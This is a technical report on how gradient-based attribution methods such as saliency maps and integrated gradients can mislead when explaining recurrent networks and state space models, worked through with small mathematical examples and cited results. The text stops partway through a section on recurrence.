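# Limits of gradient attributions for recurrent networks: local effects, global trends and fragile explanations

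## What a gradient attribution measures and how it is computed in a recurrent network

A gradient attribution is a way of explaining one prediction of a neural network. The network turns a list of numbers (pixel values, word vectors, the readings of a monitor) into an output, such as the score for a diagnosis. An attribution gives each of those numbers a score meant to reflect how much it mattered to the output. Gradient attributions base this score on the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output changes when that input moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The calculation takes little computation and works on almost any network.

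Much of the demand for such scores comes from people working with sequential data. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to identify, from a series of brain scans, which task a person was performing, and wanted to know which brain regions had mattered at which moment. In a recurrent network, an early input can affect the output only through the time steps that follow it.

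### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a vector of fixed size, from each step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y = g(h_T).$$

The function $f$ is the same at every step, and $g$ computes the output $y$ from the last state. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) compares the traditional version of $f$ with its successors, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). The traditional version applies a bounded function such as tanh to a weighted sum of the new input and the old state, so each step overwrites the state. The LSTM adds a separate memory cell and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The gates set how much old memory to keep, how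 much new content to write and how much of the cell to expose. The GRU drops the separate cell and makes the new state a weighted average of the old state and a candidate, $h_t = (1-z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t$, where the gate $z_t$ is the weight on the candidate.

A selective state space model makes the update linear in the old state and lets the coefficients depend on the current input. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) write the version in common use as $h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t$. Both $\alpha_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ come from a step size that the network computes from the current token. A larger step shrinks the old state more and gives the new token more weight. The coefficients still act as gates. In *Mamba*, which introduced this kind of model, Gu and Dao (2023) proved that with a one-dimensional state and suitable settings the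 update becomes $h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, which is the GRU's weighted average with a gate that depends only on the input.

When Gu and Dao wrote, almost every large language model was a Transformer, a network that uses attention to access earlier tokens directly and keeps no running state. Recurrent layers have since returned. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H among the open models that interleave a few attention layers with many layers of fixed-size recurrent state. When Zeng and colleagues disabled the earliest recurrent layer and left all the attention layers intact, accuracy at looking up a word in a short list fell to 0.05 or less in every model they studied.

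### The gradient through time

The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each input value, taken at one particular input. For step $t$ of a recurrent network the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\;\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\;\cdots\;\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

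Read from right to left, the formula traces a small change in $x_t$ through the state at step $t$, each later state, and finally the output. Each middle factor is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the state before it. There are $T-t$ of these factors, from none for the last input to $T-1$ for the first. For an LSTM, $h_t$ must include the memory cell. As an example, the network $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, with a single number as its state, three steps and $y = h_3$, has gradients of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for its three inputs, although the network adds each input to its state in the same way.

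Software computes the product backwards from the output by backpropagation through time. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analyses the same product because it also governs training, where it can shrink towards zero or explode as the gap between the steps widens. In a purely recurrent network that reads its output from the last state, an early token can affect the output only through all the later steps. Attention layers in hybrid models loosen this constraint by adding direct routes from early tokens to late ones.

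### From gradients to attributions

Write $F$ for the whole network as a function of the whole input, and $x_i$ for a single number in that input, say one feature at one time step. The saliency map is the plainest attribution:

$$\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|.$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is approximately linear very close to a given image, with the gradient as the weights. They interpret the resulting saliency map as showing which pixels need the least change to move the score the most. The map keeps only the size of each gradient, so it doesn't distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it.

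Gradient times input restores the sign and brings in the amount of the feature that is actually present:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The score is the amount $x_i$ would contribute if the slope at $x$ stayed constant all the way down to zero. The slope does stay constant in a linear model, but for any other model the score is an extrapolation.

Integrated gradients replaces the extrapolation with a measurement along the way. It needs a baseline $\bar x$, a reference input that stands for absence, such as a black image or a vector of zeros, and it averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input:

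$$(x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar x + \alpha(x-\bar x)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(\bar x)$, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The method therefore suits the question of how to divide that difference among the inputs, though other divisions are also defensible. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zeros and the input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients credits the whole change to $x_1$. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

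Occlusion needs no derivatives at all. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of an image and recorded what happened to the classifier's output. For one input and a baseline of zero the score is

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0),$$

and the question is how much the output would change if this input alone went missing. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that occlusion is an average slope in disguise: it equals $x_i$ times the mean of $\partial F/\partial x_i$ as $x_i$ travels from zero to its value and everything else stays fixed. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, which is why the two can disagree.

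*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) counts one forward and one backward pass for the gradient methods, so their computation grows in proportion to the sequence length $T$. Occlusion needs a new forward pass for every step it removes, so its computation grows as $T^2$. Integrated gradients needs one gradient for each point on its path. Each time step usually holds a whole vector, but the user wants one score per step. Arras and colleagues add up the scores within each vector, which preserves the total. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026) runs integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 20 points on the path, then takes the length of each step's vector of scores. This discards the signs, and the step scores need no longer add up to the change in output.

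A few relatives complete the list:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added.
- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), works backwards like a gradient. At each nonlinear unit it uses the unit's change in output divided by its change in input, both measured from a reference, and so it can register an effect where the gradient is zero.
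- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed.
- Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues built for LSTMs, splits the final hidden state into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to the rest, and scores the first part.

Gates are hard for DeepLIFT and LRP to handle because a gate multiplies one signal by another. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT loses completeness in this case, using the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ as an example (ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). At the input $(3, 1)$ the output is 2 and the baseline output is 0, so the two scores should sum to 2, but each score is 2. Arras and colleagues reply that the problem comes from sending ordinary gradients through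 the product. Some LRP variants have a special rule for products, such as giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

### Local effect, finite effect and global trend

These methods measure different things, though the results are all called "importance". A local effect is the rate at which the output changes with one input at a given point. A finite effect is the change in output when an input moves from one value to another, for example from a baseline to its actual value. A global trend is how the output varies with a feature across the whole range of the data. For $F(x) = x^2$, with data spread between −3 and 3, the local effect at $x = 1$ is 2 and the finite effect from a baseline of zero is 1. The global trend is a U-shaped curve, which can't be inferred from either number. Saliency maps measure local effects, occlusion and integrated gradients measure finite effects,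 and gradient times input estimates a finite effect from the local gradient.

Ancona and colleagues divide attribution methods into "local" and "global", but they use "global" for a feature's effect on the output for a single input, measured against a baseline. This report calls that a finite effect. Because it is measured on one input rather than across a dataset, it gives no information about a trend.

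Their example is worth working through because it is so simple. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The local effects are 1.05 and 10, whatever the investor holds, so the next dollar should go into the second investment, where it returns almost ten times as much. Now suppose the investor put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. Against a baseline of zero, the first contributes $1.05 \times 100{,}000 = 105{,}000$ dollars to the final capital and the second $10 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$ (the paper prints 1,000, a slip, since its total of 115,000 is correct only with 10,000). This reverses the ranking by local effect, since the first investment accounts for more than nine tenths of the final capital.

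Both rankings are correct, and they differ only because the input amounts differ. In a linear model, multiplying each slope by the input amount gives that input's full contribution, so gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all return 105,000 and 10,000. In a nonlinear network, the slope at the input can also differ from the slopes along the path to it. In the extreme case of saturation, the slope at the input is near zero because the output has stopped changing.

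A large gradient with respect to a hidden state shows that the output is sensitive to small changes in that state, but some current work treats it as evidence of responsibility. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026) explains why a GRU flagged a link in a changing network as anomalous. It scores each earlier snapshot by the size of the gradient of the anomaly score with respect to the hidden state at that snapshot, and presents the top scorer as the historical context "most responsible". Responsibility depends on the effect of a finite change, so to establish it one would have to replace the snapshot with something else and run the GRU again. The hidden state also carries information from all the snapshots before it, so the gradient does not measure sensitivity to that snapshot alone.

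The gradient gives the exact direction in which a tiny change to the inputs raises the output fastest, compared with other changes of the same overall size. If only one input may change, changing the one with the largest partial derivative raises the output fastest. Ancona and colleagues single out the gradient's use by attackers who want to disrupt a classifier with a barely visible change to an image. However, which changes count as the same size depends on the units. If the first investment is measured in thousands of dollars, its slope becomes 1,050, far above the other's 10, while its contribution is still \$105,000.

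Measuring global trends requires other tools, some of which combine gradients from a whole dataset. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) defines a partial dependence curve as the model's average output when one feature is set to the same value in every record and the others are left unchanged, calculated for each value in turn. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) warns that this creates records unlike any real one if features are correlated. Accumulated local effects avoid much of this problem. *RHALE* (2023) breaks the method into three steps: take the derivative with respect to the feature at each record, average the derivatives over records that share a value of the feature, and add up those averages along the feature's range.

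Values in a time series are usually correlated, so two models can agree on every input that occurs and still have different gradients. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), where "global" means one score per variable and time step over the distribution of the data, considers a series in which the second value is always $\delta$ times the first. The models $\beta x_2$ and $\beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$ then give the same output on every input in this series, but saliency and integrated gradients both gave $x_1$ a score of zero under the first model and a positive score under the second. The paper counts this as a failure. It could equally be called correct, since the second model would respond if $x_1$ alone changed. Which judgment is right depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover the function or only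 its behaviour on the data.

Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence on how far gradient attributions can mislead. Mathematical arguments can prove that a local effect may differ from a finite effect or a trend, and explain why, but they can't establish how often this happens in trained networks. Controlled tests plant the important inputs in artificial data so that wrong attributions can be identified, but the tasks are much simpler than real ones. Deletion tests remove highly scored inputs from real data and measure how the prediction changes. They can be used on realistic models, but Sundararajan and colleagues caution that the prediction score may drop simply because the damaged input is unlike anything the network was trained on. Experiments that alter the explanation without changing the predicted label measure fragility. Fragility affects how far one can rely on a single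 heat map, though a fragile map may still accurately describe the slope at its own input. Training experiments penalise unwanted gradients or push a network towards simpler behaviour, and they can show whether deliberate changes to training narrow the gap between slope and behaviour.

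## Mathematical arguments: why the slope at one input does not reveal the trend

A derivative describes the effect of a very small step and does not limit what the function does further away. The examples below show what can go wrong, using functions of one or two variables that small networks can compute or closely approximate.

### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues give a very short example, a network with one ReLU unit:

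$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

Below $x = 1$ the output is simply $x$, and from there on it stays at 1. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and only $x$ could have raised it, yet the slope at 2 is zero. Saliency and gradient times input therefore both give $x$ a score of zero. (Exactly at $x = 1$ the function has a corner and no derivative. Common software sets the slope of a ReLU at its corner to zero, so the computed score there is zero too.)

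A gradient of zero correctly indicates that slightly more or less of $x$ would not change the output, but it is a poor explanation of why the output is 1 and not 0.

Saturation is harmless when it shrinks every input's gradient by the same factor, because the ranking of the inputs does not change. This happens when a classifier's last step is a sigmoid that turns a score $z$ into a probability $p$. The sigmoid's slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$, so confident predictions have small gradients. Explaining $z$ instead of $p$ removes the effect. Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can flatten the response to one input without affecting the others.

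Occlusion can also fail here when two inputs are redundant. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and take the input $(1, 1)$. Both partial derivatives are zero. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so occlusion also gives each a score of zero, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. No pair of scores can match all three removals, since each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they compare, including integrated gradients and occlusion, predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only when the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot describe an interaction.

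Integrated gradients solves the problem in the one-variable example. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. With a single input, the score always equals the change in output. In the example with two redundant inputs, each gets one half.

The score still depends on the baseline. For the same network and the same input of 2, a baseline of 1.5 gives $x$ a score of 0 and a baseline of −1 gives it a score of 2. Both scores are correct, but they answer different comparisons. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, however much the network depends on it, because its value doesn't change between the baseline and the input. For example, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. The problem is worse for medical series, where a heart rate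 of zero doesn't stand for missing information. If the user has standardised the data, zero means an average heart rate.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's score is near zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other options, including the population mean, draws from the training data and a blurred copy of the input. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that studies should report the baseline along with the attribution scores.

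### A slope against the trend

Saturation hides an effect. A slope can also point the wrong way. Consider

$$f(x) = x + 0.2\sin(20x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 4\cos(20x).$$

The sine term never moves the function more than 0.2 from the straight line $y = x$, so over any long stretch the output rises by about 1 per unit of $x$. But the derivative varies between −3 and 5, and it is negative at about 42% of points. At $x = \pi/20 \approx 0.157$, the slope is −3 and gradient times input is −0.47, even though the output is 0.157 higher than at $x = 0$. A saliency map takes the absolute value of the slope, so it scores the input at 3, which is three times the slope of the trend.

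A small change in a function's values can change its slope by any amount. Adding $\varepsilon\sin(kx)$ changes the values by at most $\varepsilon$ but the slope by as much as $\varepsilon k$, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large. Ordinary training penalises output errors at the training examples, but its loss has no term for the slopes there. Two networks can therefore make almost the same predictions and have very different gradients.

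A natural response is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For this function, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ multiplies the oscillating part of the slope by $e^{-200s^2}$. With $s = 0.1$ the averaged slope still ranges from 0.46 to 1.54, and with $s = 0.2$ it is within 0.002 of 1 everywhere. SmoothGrad works if the noise is wide compared with the oscillations, but the user seldom knows how wide they are, and noise that is too wide also blurs real bends in the function.

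Even a perfectly smoothed gradient still measures only slope. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates this with a regression in which three features had linear effects. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both gave those features scores close to one whatever their values, because a linear effect has a constant slope. Neither score measured how much a feature had contributed to a particular prediction.

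Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) argue in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* for replacing derivatives with forward differences, $f(x+h) - f(x)$, where $h$ is a step the user cares about, such as one more room in a house. People tend to read a derivative as the effect of one more unit, but the function may depart from its tangent over that distance, so this reading can mislead even in logistic regression. For the wobbling function, a step of 1 changes the output by between 0.78 and 1.22 from any starting point. A step of 0.1 is too short to reveal the trend, because the change can be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.44. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that long steps hide the shape of the function along the way and may end at an input unlike anything in the training data.

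### Averages that cancel

Averaging slopes over a whole dataset can also hide a feature's effect. For $f(x) = x^2$ the slope is $2x$, so if the data are symmetric around zero, the positive and negative slopes cancel. The mean slope is then zero, the same as for a feature that the model ignores.

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation but loses the direction. With data spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean absolute slope of $x^2$ is 1. It is also 1 for $f(x) = x$ and for $f(x) = -x$, so the score doesn't show whether the curve is rising, falling or U-shaped.

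Accumulated local effects, which average the slopes separately at each value of the feature and then add them up, do recover the curve. The average slope at $z$ is $2z$, and adding up from −1 gives $z^2 - 1$, which is correct up to a constant. This succeeds because the slope here depends only on the feature itself. *RHALE* uses a model where it doesn't (leaving out the noise):

$$y = 0.2\,x_1 - 5\,x_2 + 10\,x_2\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_3 > 0],$$

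where the last factor is 1 if $x_3$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and all three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slope in $x_2$ is −5 for half the records and 5 for the other half. The two halves cancel at every value of $x_2$, so the accumulated curve is flat. RHALE's remedy is to plot the standard deviation of the slopes next to their average. For $x_2$ it is 5, which reveals the two opposing groups.

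The treatment of $x_3$ is less convincing. Its slope is zero with no spread, and the paper concludes that $x_3$ is unrelated to the output, assigning the whole interaction to $x_2$. But $x_3$ determines the sign of $x_2$'s effect. With $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, moving $x_3$ from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the output from −4 to 4. The derivative does not reflect this change because the output jumps once and is flat in $x_3$ on both sides of the jump. A finite difference across the jump would have detected the change.

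Scholbeck and colleagues object to summarising a nonlinear model with any single average. They use a regression tree to split the records into groups within which a feature has similar effects, and report one average per group. In this example, a split on the sign of $x_3$ would give average effects of −5 and 5 for a one-unit step in $x_2$.

### Sensitivity off the data

Correlated readings leave part of the gradient undetermined by the data. The two forecasters in *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, from July 2026, show how much. They agree whenever $x_2 = \delta x_1$, which always holds in that series:

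$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

Their gradients are

$$\nabla f_1 = (0,\ \beta), \qquad \nabla f_3 = (-\gamma\delta,\ \beta+\gamma),$$

and they differ by $\gamma(-\delta, 1)$. All the data lie on a line in the direction $(1, \delta)$, which is at right angles to that difference. Along the line both forecasts change by $\beta\delta$ for each unit of $x_1$. Across the line the data give no information at all, so $\gamma$ can take any value without affecting accuracy. Longer series have more of this freedom: if 100 readings vary in only five independent directions, the data leave the slope open in the other 95.

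The paper scored $x_1$ under both models and under a third, $f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$, on a series with added noise, where $x_1$ has its own effect. By the paper's standard, a correct method should give $x_1$ a score of zero under the first two models and a positive score under the third.

| Method | $f_1$ | $f_3$ (same forecasts as $f_1$) | $f_2$ (real effect of $x_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
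| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients follows a path from $(0,0)$ to $(x_1, \delta x_1)$ that stays on the data line. But the method still multiplies each input's partial derivative by that input's distance from the baseline, and a partial derivative describes changing one input while holding the other fixed, which never happens in this series. Under $f_3$, it assigns $-\gamma\delta x_1$ to $x_1$ and $(\beta+\gamma)\delta x_1$ to $x_2$. These attributions add up to $\beta\delta x_1$, the same total as under $f_1$, so checking completeness does not reveal the problem.

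Methods without gradients can have the same problem. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing inputs with values from other records, which creates combinations that never occur. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) altered a classifier only in regions away from the data. All altered versions kept a test accuracy of at least 99.5%, but their Shapley values differed drastically. FIT and WinIT avoid unrealistic combinations by drawing replacements from a learned model of which values are plausible given other observed values. But in the July 2026 test, they missed the real effect of $x_1$ under $f_2$. Dynamask, which replaces values with a locally blurred version of the series, barely detected it.

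The scores of 0.25 and 0.20 under $f_3$ are useful if the two readings come from different sensors and the first sensor drifts. The forecast of $f_3$ then shifts by $\gamma\delta$ for each unit of drift, while the forecast of $f_1$ doesn't change. An engineer who wants to know how a faulty sensor would affect the forecast needs the off-data sensitivity that the paper rejects.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make the general case that the right choice of attribution method depends on its use. They compare interventional Shapley values, which break the correlations between features, with observational ones, which keep them. For a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults, they reset hypothetical applicants' highest-scored features to the average. This lowered the predicted log odds of default far more when they ranked the features by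 interventional values. The result illustrates the argument but hardly tests it, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the change that resetting it produces. In their other case, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for those genes cares more about the process behind the data than about which of several correlated genes one fitted model happened to use.

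### What a correct total leaves open

Completeness made integrated gradients work on the saturated network. It is much less help with a different question that people often put to attributions: will the output go up or down if this feature increases a little from its present value? Compare

$$f_a(x) = x, \qquad f_b(x) = \min(3x,\ 2-x)$$

at the input $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 in both cases. But near $x = 1$ the first function rises and the second falls.

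Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a theorem. It needs the following assumptions:

- The method is complete. The baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case the scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over that distribution.
- The method is linear, in a narrow sense. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
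- The model class is rich. Within a window of radius $\delta$ around the feature's value it can follow whichever behaviours the user wants to tell apart, and outside the window it can continue them with two linear pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.
- The baseline puts some of its weight outside the window.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual family of Shapley-value methods, meet the first two conditions. Now pick any two behaviours inside the window, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide which of the two the model has. Call the specificity the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models in the class that rise, and the sensitivity the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that fall. Then, for every decision rule,

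$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets one half for each, which already reaches this limit. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here. The claim concerns the worst case over every model the class can represent. It doesn't imply that someone who reads integrated gradients on a real network will be wrong half the time, because trained networks could be far better behaved than the ones in the proof.

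Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical cases. They trained ten networks, none of them recurrent, on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then changed single features by up to 10% of their range and measured how the output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying the features with the largest effects. A baseline of zeros, which is the average for the standardised tabular data, generally did worse than a baseline of minimum values. Gradients and SmoothGrad did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method did much better than chance.

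For a local question, the plain gradient can outperform methods that need more computation. It distinguishes $f_a$ from $f_b$, whose slopes are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient always identifies whether a model is sensitive to a feature within a small enough window, while complete and linear methods can still fail there. As printed, their proposition uses one window for all differentiable models, which is too strong because, for any window, a steep enough parabola with its minimum at $x$ has zero slope there but still changes a lot within the window. The claim holds if the window can depend on the model, but the user usually doesn't know how small it has to be.

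Their own recommendation is to define the task precisely and then run the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters within a given range, sample values from that range, compute the output for each, and look for a change larger than some threshold $\varepsilon$. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input, $n$ evaluations detect a sensitive model with probability at least

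$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five evaluations are enough to pass 90% for a single feature. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also requires a known value of $L$. Without one, a narrow spike could sit between the samples.

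### Correlated features and retrained models

The arguments so far concern one fixed model, but many users want to learn which features matter for the outcome in general. In that case the ranking shouldn't change when someone retrains the network with a different random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear (strongly correlated with one another), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution does. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training could produce. A complete ranking decides the order of every pair of features, which is unrelated to the other sense of completeness, that attributions add up to a total.

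The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that one possible model gives income a higher score than debt, and another gives debt a higher score than income. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking puts income first for both models, and this is unfaithful to the second. Starting with debt leads to the same conflict with the first model. Caraker and colleagues also checked the result by computer in the proof language Lean. (They describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist. That is a mistake, since integrated gradients has both.)

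The argument depends entirely on the assumption that two such models exist for every pair of correlated features. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property and derive it from symmetry. Swapping the two features must leave the distribution of the data unchanged, the model class must contain the swapped version of every model, and training must involve randomness and have no built-in preference for either feature. Correlation alone isn't enough. In a set of Lending Club loans, they found three groups of correlated features but no unstable pairs, because the features in each group differed clearly in importance.

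When the features are similarly useful, the effect can be large. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and ranked the features by their average absolute Shapley values. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons between networks. When they recomputed the scores 20 times for one fixed network to measure the noise in the Shapley estimates, only 47 pairs changed order that often, so most of the instability came from retraining. The experiment didn't use gradients, but the proof applies to any numerical score.

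They propose averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. On the same dataset, with boosted decision trees, two nearly identical measures of tumour size changed order in 45% of comparisons between single models and in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but only 50 models were available, so every average of 50 was identical.

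Feature rankings do not need to stay stable across retraining if the aim is to explain one deployed model. If the old network depended on income and the retrained one depends on debt, accurate rankings for the two will differ.

The symmetry argument applies only partly to recurrent networks. Swapping the input weights of two features measured at the same time step exchanges their roles and gives another network of the same kind. No such swap exists for two time steps, because the network uses the same weights at every step and processes the steps in order. Readings at neighbouring time steps are often the most strongly correlated inputs in a series, but to show that their ranking is arbitrary, one would have to retrain the network and check whether the ranking flips.

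## Mathematical arguments: what recurrence and gates do to gradients

The gradient for an early input contains the product $J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}$, with one Jacobian $J_k = \partial h_k/\partial h_{k-1}$ for every later step. A product of many factors is usually very small or very large. For example, $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ and $1.1^{50} \approx 117$.

Pascanu and colleagues worked out when gradients vanish or explode in a traditional network, where $J_k$ combines the recurrent weight matrix $W$ with the slopes of the bounded function. These slopes are at most $\gamma$, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. If $W$ stretches every vector by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$, each step shrinks the product by at least a fixed proportion, and the gradient vanishes exponentially. (The paper states this condition using the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but the proof requires the largest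 singular value, which can be bigger.) The gradient can explode only if $W$ stretches some vector by a factor of more than $1/\gamma$. Even then it may not, because the outcome also depends on the states the network passes through, and therefore on the input.

### Fading memory

Take a network that keeps nine tenths of its state at each step and outputs the state after 50 steps:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad y = h_{50}.$$

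The slope for the first input is $0.9^{49} \approx 0.0057$. Because the network is linear, changing $x_1$ by any amount $d$ changes the output by exactly $0.9^{49}d$. The gradient has almost vanished because the input has almost no influence on the output, so a low score is correct here.

Selective state space models such as Mamba have roughly this kind of memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a single layer, the derivative of the output at step $t$ with respect to the input at step $s$ shrinks at least exponentially with the distance $t-s$. The proof assumes that the coefficients are smooth and depend only on the current input, and that a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 multiplies the old state. The largest entry sets the rate of decay, which can be slow. For example, a factor of 0.999 per step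 still leaves 37% after 1,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues also tested finite changes to the input. They trained models to classify small photographs presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, and added random noise to some of the pixels. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 0.674 to 0.126, but noise in the first 32 only cut it to 0.658. A Transformer's accuracy on the same task fell from 0.580 to 0.447 with noise in the first 32 pixels, and to 0.535 with noise in the last 32. The early pixels therefore held useful information, but Mamba made little use of it. In this case, the small gradients for early inputs correctly reflected how little those inputs affected the model's output.

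Within one layer, the slope and the finite effect of an early input's contribution to the state should agree. The coefficients at later steps depend only on the later inputs, so the contribution passes through a fixed linear map, for which the two are equal. This argument fails for a stack of layers, because the second layer's coefficients depend on the first layer's outputs.

Much of the theory in this area comes from research on training, which uses gradients with respect to the weights. These can behave quite differently from input gradients. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that weight gradients can explode as memory lengthens even when the network is stable, because changing a weight changes every update and a longer memory retains the effects of more updates. In $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with all inputs equal to 1, the state settles at $1/(1-a)$, and its derivative with respect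 to $a$ is $1/(1-a)^2$. This derivative is 100 for $a = 0.9$ and 10,000 for $a = 0.99$, but no input gradient exceeds 1 in either case. Users can therefore infer little about a network's saliency maps from the fact that its gradients exploded in training.

### A stored bit

The second network has one nonlinear unit:

$$h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

Let $x_1$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and all later inputs zero. If $x_1 = 1$, the state takes the values 0.762, 0.979 and 0.994 and settles at 0.995. The values for $x_1 = -1$ are the same with a negative sign, so the state settles at −0.995. The first input alone determines the output, even after a thousand steps.

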